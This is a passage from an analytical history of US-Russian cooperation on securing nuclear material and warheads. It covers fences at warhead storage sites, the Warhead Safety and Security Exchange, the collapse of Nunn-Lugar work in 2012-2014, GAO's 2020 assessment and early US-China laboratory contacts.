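DOE spent about as much per building at naval fuel sites as at civilian sites, and had finished almost the same share of the work. This weakens Talmadge's argument that headquarters control also slowed work at uncontroversial sites. However, the civilian projects had a head start, and DOE completed many of them by mid-1998, before the takeover could have had its full effect.

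The simplest rival explanation is that the naval sites were easier to open. In 2003 GAO wrote that access was generally good at civilian and naval fuel sites because Russia had fewer national security concerns about them. Talmadge replies that the scientists started with some of the most sensitive places, such as Site 49 and Arzamas-16, instead of working up to them.

Her reply weakens the idea that all the early sites were easy, but a fuel store is still less sensitive than a warhead plant. The Navy's behavior supports GAO's view. The Navy opened all its listed fuel buildings but let Americans into only about one in six of its warhead sites. DOE still started work at 41 of the 42 warhead sites, relying on photographs, written certificates and some visits. It began working this way in 1999, the same year it stopped new contracts at Minatom's warhead plants because it could not enter them.

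This makes the warhead sites better evidence for Talmadge's argument than the fuel sites. The Americans never had to decide how to respond to being refused access at the fuel sites, but they did at the warhead sites, where they accepted other proof and kept working.

### What one comparison can show

Americans got into sensitive Russian nuclear sites through the naval program in 1999 and 2000, when the FSB was growing stronger and relations were poor, so these conditions did not make access impossible.

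The naval program differed from the main program in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. The naval program had a different owner, a trusted go-between, a stable team, buildings that were less secret, and a senator who protected it. A better test would have been to let a small, stable team run the work at a Minatom weapons site after 1998, or to have DOE headquarters run the work at a naval site, but DOE tried neither.

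The comparison with Elektrostal suggests that the owner's willingness was essential, and the warhead sites suggest that even a willing owner would show less where a site was more sensitive. Within those limits, the stable team and joint planning probably helped the cooperation last. The Russians evidently thought so, since they twice insisted on keeping the same Americans.

### The case for central control

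DOE officials doubted that a large program could run this way. Leonard Spector, a former senior DOE official, told Talmadge, "You can't just rely on individuals once a program becomes this large." The main program covered 216 buildings at civilian and weapons sites, six times as many as the naval fuel program, and a team of four could not have known them all. Officials also had a legal duty to control the money, and leaving a laboratory in charge because a senator protected it would not have reassured them.

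They could also point to poor results at sites where scientists had led. Talmadge's ratings of the sites where work began do not show whether the material became safer. By late 2000, DOE's survey team had found six sites in Russia where the work had reduced risk little or not at all. Three of the six (Sarov, Tomsk-7 and the Bochvar Institute in Moscow) were among the nine sites that Talmadge credits to the laboratory track, and the other three were among the government track's 17.

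These ratings are imperfect evidence. The poor result at Sarov was partly due to the lack of access that headquarters was trying to overcome. But a central reviewer could catch mistakes like the one at Tomsk-7, where the scientists had not checked what they were protecting.

The naval program also came under tighter control as it grew and moved on to warheads. Both governments wanted closer oversight, and DOE added staff in Washington to manage the program. Maerli reported in 2002 that procedures had become more complicated and negotiations were taking longer.

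## Protecting warheads in storage and the exchange on warhead safety

The Navy held only part of Russia's warhead stockpile. The 12th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defense ran the large national storage sites and shared control of smaller ones at military bases. It asked the Pentagon for fences but, until 2003, let Americans visit only two sites, as demonstrations. But around 2000, the directorate and Sandia, the American laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, began testing monitors for warhead containers.

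### Blankets, containers and railcars

Some of the earliest American aid for protecting warheads was equipment that Russian soldiers could use out of Americans' sight. In the early 1990s, as Russia brought warheads home from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, the United States supplied armored blankets to shield them from gunfire, along with stronger containers and safer railcars. By September 2006 the Pentagon had spent more than $125 million on protecting warheads in transit, according to GAO. It had helped maintain 200 secure railcars and had supplied 15 armored cars for guards, and it was buying up to 100 more cars for warheads.

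Smith, who oversaw the aid at the Pentagon in the 1990s, writes in *Consolidating Threat Reduction* that the Russians must have expected to find hidden sensors in American-built containers and railcars. He says that Russia accepted the equipment because it badly wanted the warheads back, and that the United States had decided not to use the program for spying under any circumstances. General Yevgeny Maslin, who then commanded the 12th Main Directorate, vouched for the Americans to other Russian officials.

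From 1992 Sandia worked on a container for pits, the plutonium cores of dismantled warheads. Jerry Freedman, who took part, recalled that the work involved two sensitive subjects, the size of Russian pits and the heat they gave off. The designers needed to know both because the container had to fit the pit and keep it from overheating. Il'kaev of Arzamas-16, who led the Russian side, decided which questions the engineers needed to settle and dismissed the others.

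Freedman's account comes from Hecker, in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement*, which collects the memories of 22 people from both countries. Unlike the 1996 Los Alamos round table, it includes Russians, but nearly all the speakers had worked on the cooperation and were proud of it.

### How the fences sat unused

The Pentagon and the Russian Ministry of Defense agreed in 1995 to work on security at warhead sites. In late 1997 the Pentagon began delivering the 123 kilometers of fencing that the ministry had requested for 52 locations. The fencing had three layers, with sensors to detect intruders. The ministry had promised to install it at its own expense.

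In spring 2002 the ministry reported that it had put up 42 kilometers, about a third, and it was more than two years behind schedule on the rest. Digges (2002), reporting for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, described security equipment lying untouched in its crates. The ministry lacked the money for experienced contractors, who would have charged about $1 million per kilometer by the Pentagon's estimate. That comes to about $81 million for the remaining 81 kilometers.

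The Pentagon would not pay for the work without seeing the sites, because American procurement rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulations, kept it from paying for anything it could not inspect. Pentagon officials told GAO that they needed access to the perimeters, the entry gates and the guards' buildings, where most of the equipment would go, but not to the bunkers where the warheads were stored.

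The ministry's progress report shows why the Pentagon wanted to see the sites. It gave a total of 42 kilometers of fence but did not say where the fence was or how many sites had received any. The 52 locations needed an average of about 2.4 kilometers each, so the total could have meant complete fences at about 18 sites, or fences at all 52 that covered only about a third of the perimeter on average and that a thief could walk around.

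After the fences, the Pentagon planned to install systems that would control who entered the storage areas and detect unauthorized entry into the bunkers, including by the site's own staff. This second stage cost about $10 million per site, ten times as much as the first, and required a study of each site's weak points. The Pentagon had spent $35 million testing the equipment at a center near Moscow, but by early 2003 it had not installed the full set at any of the directorate's storage sites.

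Former and current American officials told Digges about a proposal to get around the rule by accepting a Polaroid of someone holding that day's newspaper in front of a new fence. Like the assurances at Minatom's sites, such a picture would have been partial proof, since it could not show where the fence was or whether it went all the way around.

### Why the Russian military refused

A source at the FSB told Digges that the American shipments could be full of spy equipment. The fear had some basis, because the fences had electronic sensors and would stand beside nuclear weapons. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the military had already put warheads in American-built railcars and installed 42 kilometers of the fencing. According to Smith, Maslin's message of trust did not change even after the revelation that the United States had used intelligence devices during UN weapons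 inspections in Iraq. But an American visitor would have learned things that delivered equipment could not easily reveal, such as where the site was and how the guards worked.

The directorate also said Russian law forbade the visits. Smith reports that its officers gave obscure answers when asked which law. American legal experts thought the Russians could justify their position, but also that the two countries' 1992 agreement on weapons security could be read as permitting access. The legal objection lost its force once the Russian prime minister wanted a different answer, so it was probably more of a bargaining position than a reason for refusing the visits.

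Smith emphasizes pride. He asks the reader to imagine the commander of a storage site, an officer in an elite corps that had guarded warheads successfully for half a century. The commander lacks money from his superiors, and now a team of foreigners will look for faults in his work and his superiors will learn of those faults. Smith quotes no such commander, but his reconstruction gives a motive for resisting that is unrelated to spying.

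Russia also had military reasons to restrict access. Its plans relied on short-range nuclear weapons to make up for weak conventional forces, and the army would not have wanted Americans at the bases where it kept those weapons ready.

The Russian Navy's warhead sites suggest that the American rule of access before work was flexible. The Pentagon had insisted on that order, but DOE began work at the Navy's sites mostly on the basis of photographs and certificates, and much of the access came later. By January 2003, DOE had paid for upgrades at 33 of the 36 sites (a recount had reduced the total from 42). Its staff had visited 24 of those 33, some as many as four times, but had never seen the other nine.

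American officials offered GAO two explanations for the difference. Russian officers may have found the civilians DOE sent less threatening than visitors from the Pentagon, and the directorate may have considered long-term storage sites more sensitive than the Navy's piers and bases. The second explanation is incomplete, because DOE also upgraded all five of the Navy's storage sites, where the Ministry of Defense shared control. Those five may have been among the nine that DOE had not visited.

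### How the storage sites opened

On April 1, 2002, Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov decided to let American specialists into four storage sites, a number that later rose to six. They could inspect each site three times, and only in the areas where the United States was paying for work. Smith observes that this was just enough to satisfy the American rules. He thinks Kasyanov, a former finance minister, wanted goodwill he could use in economic negotiations. That is a guess about motive, but the narrow terms suggest that the Russian government wanted the money and wanted to give up as little as possible for it.

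By then the Americans had suspended their own program. In January 2002 the Bush administration refused to certify that Russia was keeping its arms control commitments, and the Pentagon could not sign contracts for new warhead security projects for eight months. Luongo, a co-author of *Renewing the Partnership*, told Digges that Russia had quietly invited the Americans to inspect eight sensitive sites, after years of American requests, and that the suspension had ended the offer. He said the administration had acted "to make an ideological point."

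The suspension did delay the work. The Pentagon had planned to sign a contract for full upgrades at eight storage sites earlier in 2002 but did not sign one, for $83 million, until that September. Even without the suspension, the contractors would probably have had to wait, because the two militaries were still negotiating the procedures for visits and did not sign an access agreement until February 2003. Luongo's fear that the invitation might never be repeated proved wrong within a year.

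In January 2003, just as the sites were opening, the US government added another restriction. It barred aid to most operational sites, where Russian forces load warheads onto missiles or submarines, because better security there might make Russia's forces more effective. DOE had already upgraded 24 such naval sites, believing that better security at a pier would not strengthen the submarines docked there. GAO took no position on whether it would. Under the new guidelines, DOE had to cut back its plans at sites where the Russians had asked for help.

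The Bratislava summit in February 2005 widened access further. Russia offered 15 more warhead sites, and DOE took on seven and the Pentagon eight. GAO published these counts, which run through September 2006, in February 2007.

| Type of warhead site | Finished | To be finished by the end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, with storage bunkers | 17 | 24 |
| Temporary, such as rail transfer points | 45 | 11 |
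| All | 62 | 35 |

Of the 62 completed sites, DOE had finished 50 and the Pentagon 12. The two departments had done about 40 percent of the planned work at permanent sites and 80 percent at temporary ones, so the total overstates progress at the permanent sites. Temporary sites still mattered, since Pentagon officials thought warheads were most vulnerable where crews moved them between trains and trucks.

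Russia had let Americans in to install equipment but had not agreed to let them return. The departments had no arrangement for follow-up visits to 44 permanent sites (GAO's table adds up to only 41). Without one, they could not check whether the guards were maintaining the equipment and might not be able to spend the money set aside for its upkeep.

### The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange

The agreement on warhead safety grew out of a Russian request. In December 1992, Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos to discuss a storage facility asked for a separate meeting about dismantling warheads. They said dismantlement was on schedule but some problems might slow it down, and Il'kaev named several areas where the two sides might consult each other.

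While the laboratories waited for Washington to respond, Sandia set aside $1 million from its weapons program and, with the State Department's approval, began holding joint seminars. The seminars covered relatively safe topics, including accident-resistant containers and hazardous materials. By the end of September 1993, the American laboratories had 40 small projects under way with Russian colleagues, worth $500,000 in total. Rodion Voznyuk, a weapons analyst at Chelyabinsk-70, told Hecker that the seminars let Russian security officers see that scientists could talk without breaking the rules.

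The Russians presented a draft agreement in October 1993. Mikhailov and the US energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange on December 16, 1994, and it took effect the following June.

A joint steering committee oversaw three working groups, each with an American and a Russian co-chair:

- Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 led the work on dismantling warheads.
- Sandia and VNIIA, a Moscow institute that did similar work to Sandia's, dealt with protecting warheads by external means, mainly in storage and transport.
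- Livermore and Chelyabinsk-70 dealt with emergencies and the handling of sensitive information.

The groups moved at different speeds. German Smirnov, VNIIA's chief designer, said that his group with Sandia progressed more easily because its subject was the least sensitive. The Russians had first asked about dismantlement in 1992, but the two sides did not hold a workshop on dismantlement safety until June 2000, in Sarov. There, Livermore specialists described how they used a common solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide, to remove high explosives that had stuck to other warhead parts. The Russians called this "a gift" from the United States.

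### Monitoring a closed container

VNIIA and Sandia had each built a system to monitor the condition of a warhead inside its container. They exchanged systems, so neither laboratory had to rely on the other's description of its equipment. VNIIA tested the American system, and Sandia tested the Russian one, known as AMIS. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA said the tests proved that both systems worked and did much the same job.

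From about 2000, the TOBOS project brought this work to the Russian military. The name is a Russian abbreviation that means roughly "technologies for the safety of dangerous systems" and does not mention warheads. The 12th Main Directorate offered a Defense Ministry research center in the north of St. Petersburg as the test site. Specialists there tested versions of AMIS for storage buildings, road vehicles and trains. Sviridov thought TOBOS was the only project under the agreement that actively involved weapons laboratories and military agencies from both countries.

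The directorate could agree to this more easily than to a visit, because the Americans did not need to see a real storage site. Focusing on the container also let engineers discuss how to detect a change in its condition without either country revealing the design of the warhead inside.

The scientists had used similar methods before. In the joint nuclear tests of 1988, Soviet specialists at first could not explain their worry about the American cables without giving away a secret. They found that the sensitive information was in the high-frequency part of the signal, which the Americans did not need to measure the explosion, and the two sides could filter it out. The engineers working on pit containers likewise identified the few facts that the job required and left out the rest.

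Olga Vorontsova of Sarov described three categories of information: what the two sides could never exchange, what they could share only with each other, and what anyone in the world could know. Most of the program's work fell into the second. When Arkady Brish, a veteran designer at VNIIA, went to lecture at Sandia, Mikhailov told him he could explain the broad approach but should not go into details.

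The effect of TOBOS on real warheads is less certain than that of the fences. Sviridov said the Russian Defense Ministry later worked on introducing some of the technology at its own facilities, but he did not say how many. Russia was not asking the United States to pay for the work or check it.

### How the exchange ended

When the two governments renewed the agreement in 2000, they added dismantlement "transparency" in a deliberately ambiguous sentence. Transparency meant ways for one country to confirm that the other was taking its warheads apart. The laboratories held dozens of workshops and developed methods for this, but neither government ever used them.

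The new subject was closer to secret information than the old one. Voznyuk recalled that his institute wanted to build computer models of dismantlement, but the authorities refused. In 2003 Russian officials told the institute not to sign new contracts. American participants complained that the program had lost its original focus as more laboratories joined and Washington added aims such as arms control.

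The agreement expired in 2005. According to Vorontsova, the American side proposed extra documents on liability and intellectual property in 2006, and the discussions took a great deal of time but created no legal basis for new contracts. Sandia had no new projects by 2006 and finished the remaining ones by 2009. Russian security concerns and American legal demands both contributed, and the participants disagree about which mattered more.

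### Ding's theory

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that whether a nuclear state will help a rival make its weapons safer depends on how complex the protection is.

A country can share a simple protection by describing the concept. A rival's engineers can then build their own version, and the country reveals almost nothing about its own weapons. A complex protection is harder to share because much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten, and engineers learn it by working on the device with people who already understand it. The device may also be so closely tied to the warhead that explaining it would reveal details of the warhead. Scientists from the two countries therefore need years of contact to learn what the other side needs and how to provide it safely.

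His main example of a simple protection is an early permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a warhead. In the early 1960s the United States let the Soviet Union know about these locks without having to hand one over or explain an American bomb. By the 1990s, American locks were far more sophisticated and sat deep inside the weapon, so a useful explanation would have revealed much more.

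Ding compares four cases.

| Partner | Protection | Contact between weapons scientists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Simple | Little | The United States shared the idea |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Long and close | The two sides worked on it together |
| China, 1990s | Complex | Began, then broke off | The United States withheld it |
| Pakistan, around 2001 | Complex | Little | The United States withheld it |

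American officials feared that extremists might get hold of a Pakistani weapon, so they had a strong reason to help. They provided general security assistance but not advanced locks, which supports Ding's view that a shared danger is not enough to bring about such help. However, Pakistan's legal position was also different, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognize it as a nuclear-weapon state and restricts the help the United States can give to such a country's weapons program. American lawyers could have objected even if the two countries' scientists had known each other for years.

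The slow progress toward the Sarov workshop fits the theory better. Dismantlement was the most sensitive subject, and specialists formally discussed it only after seven and a half years of contact. Yet the most useful thing the Russians learned at the workshop was simple technical help, the name of a solvent. The two sides had needed the contact mainly so that one could mention the problem and the other could say how it had dealt with it.

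### Whether the fences fit the theory

The fencing for the storage sites shows that even simple protections can be slow to pass between rivals. A fence is one of the simplest protections, and its design reveals nothing about a warhead. Yet about two-thirds of the fencing was still not in place more than four years after deliveries began, while the same Russian directorate was cooperating on a far more complex monitoring system.

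Ding could reply that the technology did pass easily. The Russians received the fencing, knew how to put it up and installed 42 kilometers of it. They could not get American money for the rest because the money came with inspections. His theory is mainly about the secrets of the country giving the help, but the secrets at the storage sites belonged to Russia, which was receiving it.

This reply preserves the theory but narrows it to say that a simple protection is easy to share when the giver does not need to check how the other side uses it. In the 1960s, the United States could share the idea of a coded lock without asking whether any Soviet warhead had one. If it had paid for the locks and asked to inspect them, the Soviet government would almost certainly have refused.

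The location of the equipment explains the military's objections to visitors better than its complexity does, though complexity helps explain how much contact the scientists needed. Blankets and railcars were simple, and Russia accepted them early. The Americans could also hand them over away from the storage sites and rely on Russian intermediaries to check the railcars. Inspecting a fence, however, required going to the secret site. TOBOS was technically complex, but its specialists could test it at a research center.

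TOBOS is also weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears. Ding expects complex protections to be difficult because they may expose the weapon, but the TOBOS monitors worked on a closed container, and the group responsible for them had the least sensitive subject in the program. Russian and American scientists showed that they could cooperate close to a warhead, but they did not have to explain a device as deeply embedded in the weapon as a modern lock.

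## How the cooperation ended, 2012–2014

American work on Russian weapons depended on an agreement that the two governments had signed in 1992 and extended in 1999 and 2006. It gave American staff and contractors legal protection in Russia, and it was due to expire in June 2013. Russia refused to extend the agreement again and had stopped most of the remaining work by the end of 2014.

### The refusal of October 2012

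The Obama administration opened talks on an extension in July 2012. Senator Lugar, who visited Moscow that August, told reporters that the American draft was virtually identical to the existing agreement, according to Collina in *Nunn-Lugar Program's Future Uncertain*. Lugar expected trouble because the draft did nothing to resolve the dispute over liability for accidents, which had nearly blocked the 2006 renewal.

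On October 10 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Russia was leaving the program. The Foreign Ministry said the American proposal did not fit its ideas about cooperation and asked for "a more modern legal framework". *Nuclear Disarmament Program's End Draws Near* (von Twickel, 2012) quotes Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, as saying that Russia's "financial capabilities are now substantially bigger" and that it wanted to work with the United States as an equal. He added that the government had considered leaving in 2006 and that most of the work was finished.

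Neither statement mentioned spying. That motive was reported second hand, in the newspaper Kommersant, and accounts disagree about who its sources were. RIA Novosti's *Russia Walks Out of Nunn-Lugar Agreement* says American officials told Kommersant that their Russian counterparts had stressed the need to guard state secrets. Digges (2012) attributes Kommersant's claims, including a fear that the program gave Americans too much access to weapons sites, to unnamed officials at the Russian Foreign Ministry.

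Some Russians wanted to keep the program. A source at the Defense Ministry told Kommersant that the ministry would have to find new money, because the state arms program included none. Alexander Khramchikhin, a Russian military analyst, dismissed the worry about access. "Real secrets are divulged only by treason or stupidity," he said.

### The narrower agreement of June 2013

Lugar and the administration thought Russia wanted to change the program rather than end it, and at first they were largely right. On June 14, 2013, three days before the old agreement expired, the two governments signed a replacement, a protocol to a 2003 agreement under which mainly European countries had helped Russia with nuclear waste and reactor safety.

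Under the protocol, Americans could keep working on the security of nuclear material, on customs controls and on converting research reactors to safer fuel. Russia would finish destroying its old missiles and chemical weapons without American help. Russia would also take "full responsibility" for protecting its warheads, according to the US State Department's *New Legal Framework for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (2013). Horner and Collina note in *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back* that the protocol's list of Russian agencies included Rosatom but not the Ministry of Defense.

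This ended American help at warhead storage sites. The two sides had installed most of the equipment by then, but some of the planned training, testing and maintenance never happened, Matthew Bunn wrote in *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*, a January 2015 Belfer Center post.

Russia got better terms on liability under the protocol. The 1992 agreement had shielded the US government and its contractors from virtually all claims, so Russia bore the cost even when an American contractor caused an accident. Now Russia could notify the United States of a claim and go to court if the two sides didn't reach an understanding within 90 days. American staff kept much of their personal protection. Inside Defense reported that Russia could prosecute them only if it believed they had meant to cause harm.

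In September 2013 the US energy secretary and the head of Rosatom signed another agreement, which covered research on nonproliferation as well as reactor technology. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, described the two countries as equal partners, each paying its own costs. In December, DOE and Rosatom agreed to expand cooperation between their laboratories.

Work at the sites went less well. In March 2014 Anne Harrington, a senior DOE official, said that efforts to secure nuclear material in Russia had stalled since the old agreement expired (Guarino, 2014, *U.S. Nuclear Security Efforts in Russia Stalled Amid Ongoing Ukraine Crisis*). Roth says that many months were lost because Russian agencies dragged out the move to the new agreement.

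### Crimea and the meeting of December 2014

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. The United States responded by cutting off nearly all cooperation with Russia except on nuclear security and arms control. The cuts included cooperation on nuclear energy and science, which Russia valued more. In March, the United States suspended a joint working group on nuclear energy and security. In May, DOE barred Russian scientists from doing research in its laboratories and American scientists from doing research in Russian ones.

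In October 2014, Russia told the United States that it would not attend the next nuclear security summit, part of a series President Obama had started. Then, at a meeting in a Moscow hotel, Russian officials said they would accept no more American help protecting their largest stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The two sides recorded this in a three-page agreement signed on December 16, according to a Boston Globe report excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Alliance* (2015).

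The table combines the State Department's account of the 2013 protocol with Bunn's list of what survived the December meeting.

| American-backed work | After June 2013 | After December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead storage sites | Ended | Ended |
| Nuclear weapons complex | Allowed | Ended |
| Plants processing nuclear material in bulk | Allowed | Ended |
| Kurchatov Institute and a few other sites outside Rosatom and the military | Allowed | Continued |
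| Security rules, with Russia's civilian nuclear regulator | Allowed | Continued |
| Return of Russian-supplied uranium from other countries | Allowed | Continued |

Rosatom also let the Americans finish a few projects, including some at three facilities with small amounts of material.

At the same time, Congress gave DOE none of the $92.3 million it had requested for the work in Russia in fiscal year 2015, according to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics*. Roth writes that money left over from earlier years would still have paid for a substantial program if Russia had allowed one.

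The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2016) wrongly puts the takeover of Crimea after the December announcement, which would rule out the takeover as a cause.

### Why Russia ended the work

Russia's decisions to reject the extension in 2012 and to end most of the remaining work in 2014 need partly different explanations. The first came before Russia annexed Crimea, so the annexation cannot explain it. Liability helps explain the first decision, but Russia had won better liability terms by the time it made the second.

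Russia's recovered finances made both decisions possible but don't fully explain either. The economy had already been growing for years when Russia opened more warhead sites in 2005 and renewed the agreement in 2006. By the end of 2014 the economy was in trouble again, and Russia still turned down a program for which the United States had budgeted about $100 million a year. The recovery probably mattered because it let Russian officials who disliked the program for other reasons act on their objections.

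The Russians' dislike of being aid recipients was closely tied to their fear of spying. The United States inspected Russian sites because it was paying for the work there. The Arms Control Association's *Russian-U.S. Cooperative Threat Reduction Beyond Nunn-Lugar and Ukraine* points out that Russia was paying for nothing in the United States, so its specialists had no equivalent right to see American sites. Kenneth Luongo, who also co-wrote *Renewing the Partnership*, told Digges in 2012 that liability would be an "easy fix", but he thought it would be much harder to change the Pentagon's rule that all the money Russia spent must be open to inspection. Paul Walker, a former congressional staff member, told Horner and Collina that Russia had "no doubt decided that the meager funds weren't worth the foreign intrusion". He was guessing, but his explanation accounts for the timing, because the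 inspections had always been unwelcome and the money now mattered less.

Even the White House accepted part of the Russian complaint. In June 2013, Ben Rhodes, a spokesman for the National Security Council, said Russia's concerns were "well founded in some respects", according to China Daily's *US, Russia to sign new deal on nuke reduction* (2013). The article also quotes him as calling the old agreement's approach "very aggressive and intrusive", but *U.S. and Russia Sign New Anti-Proliferation Deal* (Earle, 2013) presents those words as Rhodes's account of the Kremlin's complaint.

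Russia closed its warhead sites to Americans first and its weapons complex second, while several civilian sites stayed open. This order is consistent with a concern for secrecy, but it also follows who owned the sites. The Kurchatov Institute, which belonged to neither Rosatom nor the military, kept working with Americans even though it held hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The FSB had imposed restrictions since the 1990s and still disliked the visits, but there is no public evidence that a particular spying case led Russia to close either the warhead sites or the weapons complex.

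Russia's annexation of Crimea is the best explanation for the second decision. As late as December 2013, Russia was still signing agreements to expand cooperation, but a year later, after the annexation and the American response to it, Russia had stopped most of the work. Roth and Bunn (2015) argue in *The Real Nuclear Nightmare When It Comes to U.S.-Russian Ties* that Russia cut off the nuclear cooperation the United States wanted in retaliation for losing the kind Russia wanted. Bunn also told PRI (2015) that with relations so bad, it was "no longer politically sustainable" for Russian leaders to present their country as needing American help.

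The program had survived Russia's 2008 war with Georgia. The United States suspended many other joint security programs after that war, but the work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons continued largely uninterrupted. By 2014 the program had fewer defenders in Moscow. Putin had agreed to expand it in 2005, but according to Roth he returned to the presidency in 2012 convinced that the United States was trying to undermine him. If Russia had not annexed Crimea, a smaller program would probably have continued for a few years. The United States had planned to help Russia maintain its security systems until January 2018.

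Each side blamed the other. Rosatom said in January 2015 that DOE had canceled visits by scientists in 2014, and that it would resume work "strictly on the basis of equality, mutual benefit and respect". American officials replied that they had wanted the security work to continue. William Tobey, a former US nonproliferation official at the Belfer Center, criticized Moscow for ending the cooperation and Washington for failing to see it coming. Anton Khlopkov, who runs a research center in Moscow, told Oswald that it was "humiliating" for Americans to keep questioning Russia's commitment to nuclear security (*Chill With Russia Brings Nuclear Insecurity*, 2015).

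The Americans had sometimes needed help too. In the 1990s, Bunn writes, Russian experts found a serious bug in American accounting software that could make nuclear material disappear from the records, a discovery that benefited both countries. But by 2016, restarting the work would have required more than better terms for the scientists. According to Hecker (2016), Putin wanted the United States to reduce NATO's forces in its newer member states, repeal sanctions on Russian officials and compensate Russia for the economic sanctions imposed since 2014.

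### What GAO found in 2020

In February 2020, GAO published an assessment of 25 Russian sites with weapons-usable material where DOE was working in 2010. The assessment did not cover warheads or Ministry of Defense sites, and the public version leaves out classified details about individual sites and risks.

The auditors concluded that DOE had finished many of its planned projects, but they could not determine what share because DOE's records were incomplete. Staff estimated that they had finished 90 percent of the projects at one site and less at others. At another site, Russian workers had not finished installing several kilometers of fence, guard towers and sensors when the cooperation ended. The site planned to complete the job, but the Americans could not check whether it did. Russia also ended the cooperation before signing contracts for two projects at one site. A $1 million project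 would have moved the guards' building so that the guards could respond faster, and a $300,000 project would have provided new software for the alarm station and other systems.

DOE had also been rating how well each site could run its security without American help, in seven areas such as training, maintenance and testing. The last ratings, mostly from 2012 to 2014, included about 50 percent more high scores and 50 percent fewer low scores than those GAO reported in 2010, but many sites still scored low in some areas. The most common concerns in the American teams' final reports included slow guards, weak testing and a lack of money for upkeep. Some cameras and monitors from the early years were already obsolete.

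Almost everything the United States knew about individual sites dated from 2014 or earlier. Few Americans had visited since, so DOE could no longer check whether a radiation monitor at a storage building's door still worked. Russia refused to let GAO interview its officials. GAO also asked the CIA for information on threats to the nuclear material but did not get it.

Experts outside government told GAO that Russian sites had probably kept up their defenses against outsiders but were unlikely to be doing enough about theft by employees. The experts could not inspect the sites, so these were informed guesses, but they fit what was known before the cooperation ended. Roth reports that Russian rules did not require sites to run analyses that would reveal someone stealing small amounts over a long period. He adds that in 2010 the commander of a warhead storage site lost his post, reportedly in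 part over accusations that he had stolen American money meant for security upgrades.

One expert thought the security services' tighter control of the closed cities might have temporarily reduced the danger from employees, but worried that sites would rely on guards and neglect their accounting of nuclear material.

American law also kept the United States from learning more about Russian nuclear security. Since fiscal year 2015, Congress had largely barred DOE from paying for new work in Russia. The energy secretary could waive the ban, but no secretary had. From fiscal year 2017, a waiver required an urgent nuclear threat in Russia and the agreement of the secretaries of state and defense. DOE told Congress in 2019 that it could not monitor the security it had paid for because it could not sign even modest contracts. GAO could not tell whether lifting the ban would help, because Russia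 might still refuse to cooperate.

### Accusations about biological laboratories

In other former Soviet countries, the Nunn-Lugar program also paid for laboratories that study dangerous diseases. By 2013 there were recurring allegations that the one in Tbilisi, Georgia, was a biological weapons facility, and Russia's Defense Ministry made a similar charge in 2018. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the ministry said that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were also a cover for weapons work. The United States, Georgia and Ukraine replied that the laboratories existed to detect and control outbreaks. Foreign experts who toured the Tbilisi laboratory in November 2018 reported seeing nothing inconsistent with peaceful work, though a short visit could not rule out everything. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council in 2022 that the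 UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine but had no mandate to investigate. When Russia asked the Council for a formal investigation that November, only Russia and China voted in favor, three members voted against and ten abstained. Russia's documents showed that the United States had funded work on dangerous pathogens, which it had never hidden, but not that anyone was making weapons.

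## American and Chinese weapons laboratories and the Cox Report

American weapons laboratories also worked with China's in the 1990s. In 1999 a US House committee reported that China had stolen American warhead designs, and China broke off the exchange in response. In Russia, by contrast, the host's security service had accused the visitors of spying.

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives the fullest account of the exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. Hecker ran Los Alamos until 1997 and pushed for the exchange, so he is partly defending his own work.

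### Intelligence officers at the Chinese test site

The contacts began with Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai who was close to China's weapons program. He first came to Los Alamos in 1978 with a scientific delegation. In 1982 he got Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, into Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site in the northwestern desert. Agnew picked up pieces of rock there and gave them to Los Alamos to analyze.

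Five more Americans visited Lop Nur in June 1990. Two of them, John Hopkins and his wife Adele, were weapons scientists. The other three worked in intelligence, including the heads of intelligence at Los Alamos and DOE. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Behind the bamboo curtain* (2020), Hopkins and one of the intelligence staff, Terry Hawkins, recall that their hosts knew which visitors worked in intelligence. At dinner the Chinese liked to ask the man from DOE to explain what he did. When Adele Hopkins said in her hotel room that she would like some ice water, a man with a tray knocked two minutes later, and the couple concluded that the room was bugged.

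Hawkins was counting his steps from the entrance of a test tunnel when the general escorting him smiled and offered to tell him the distance. Hopkins and the Los Alamos intelligence chief, Danny Stillman, were counting too. The distance from the bomb to the entrance is a clue to the power of the explosion. Pan writes in *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy* that what the visitors learned about the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons.

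Ding counts nine trips by American weapons scientists. The number may be higher, because Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game* reports that China invited Stillman alone at least ten times. When Stillman wrote a book about what he saw, the CIA objected to about 15 percent of it, according to FAS's *China's Nuclear Weapons*.

The FSB's Zelenkin had no public proof that the Americans visiting Sarov were intelligence officers, whereas China knowingly admitted some intelligence officers, according to Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear policy. Wu writes in the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* that China also knew the visits would give the United States intelligence about its weapons, and accepted this because the two countries trusted each other relatively well.

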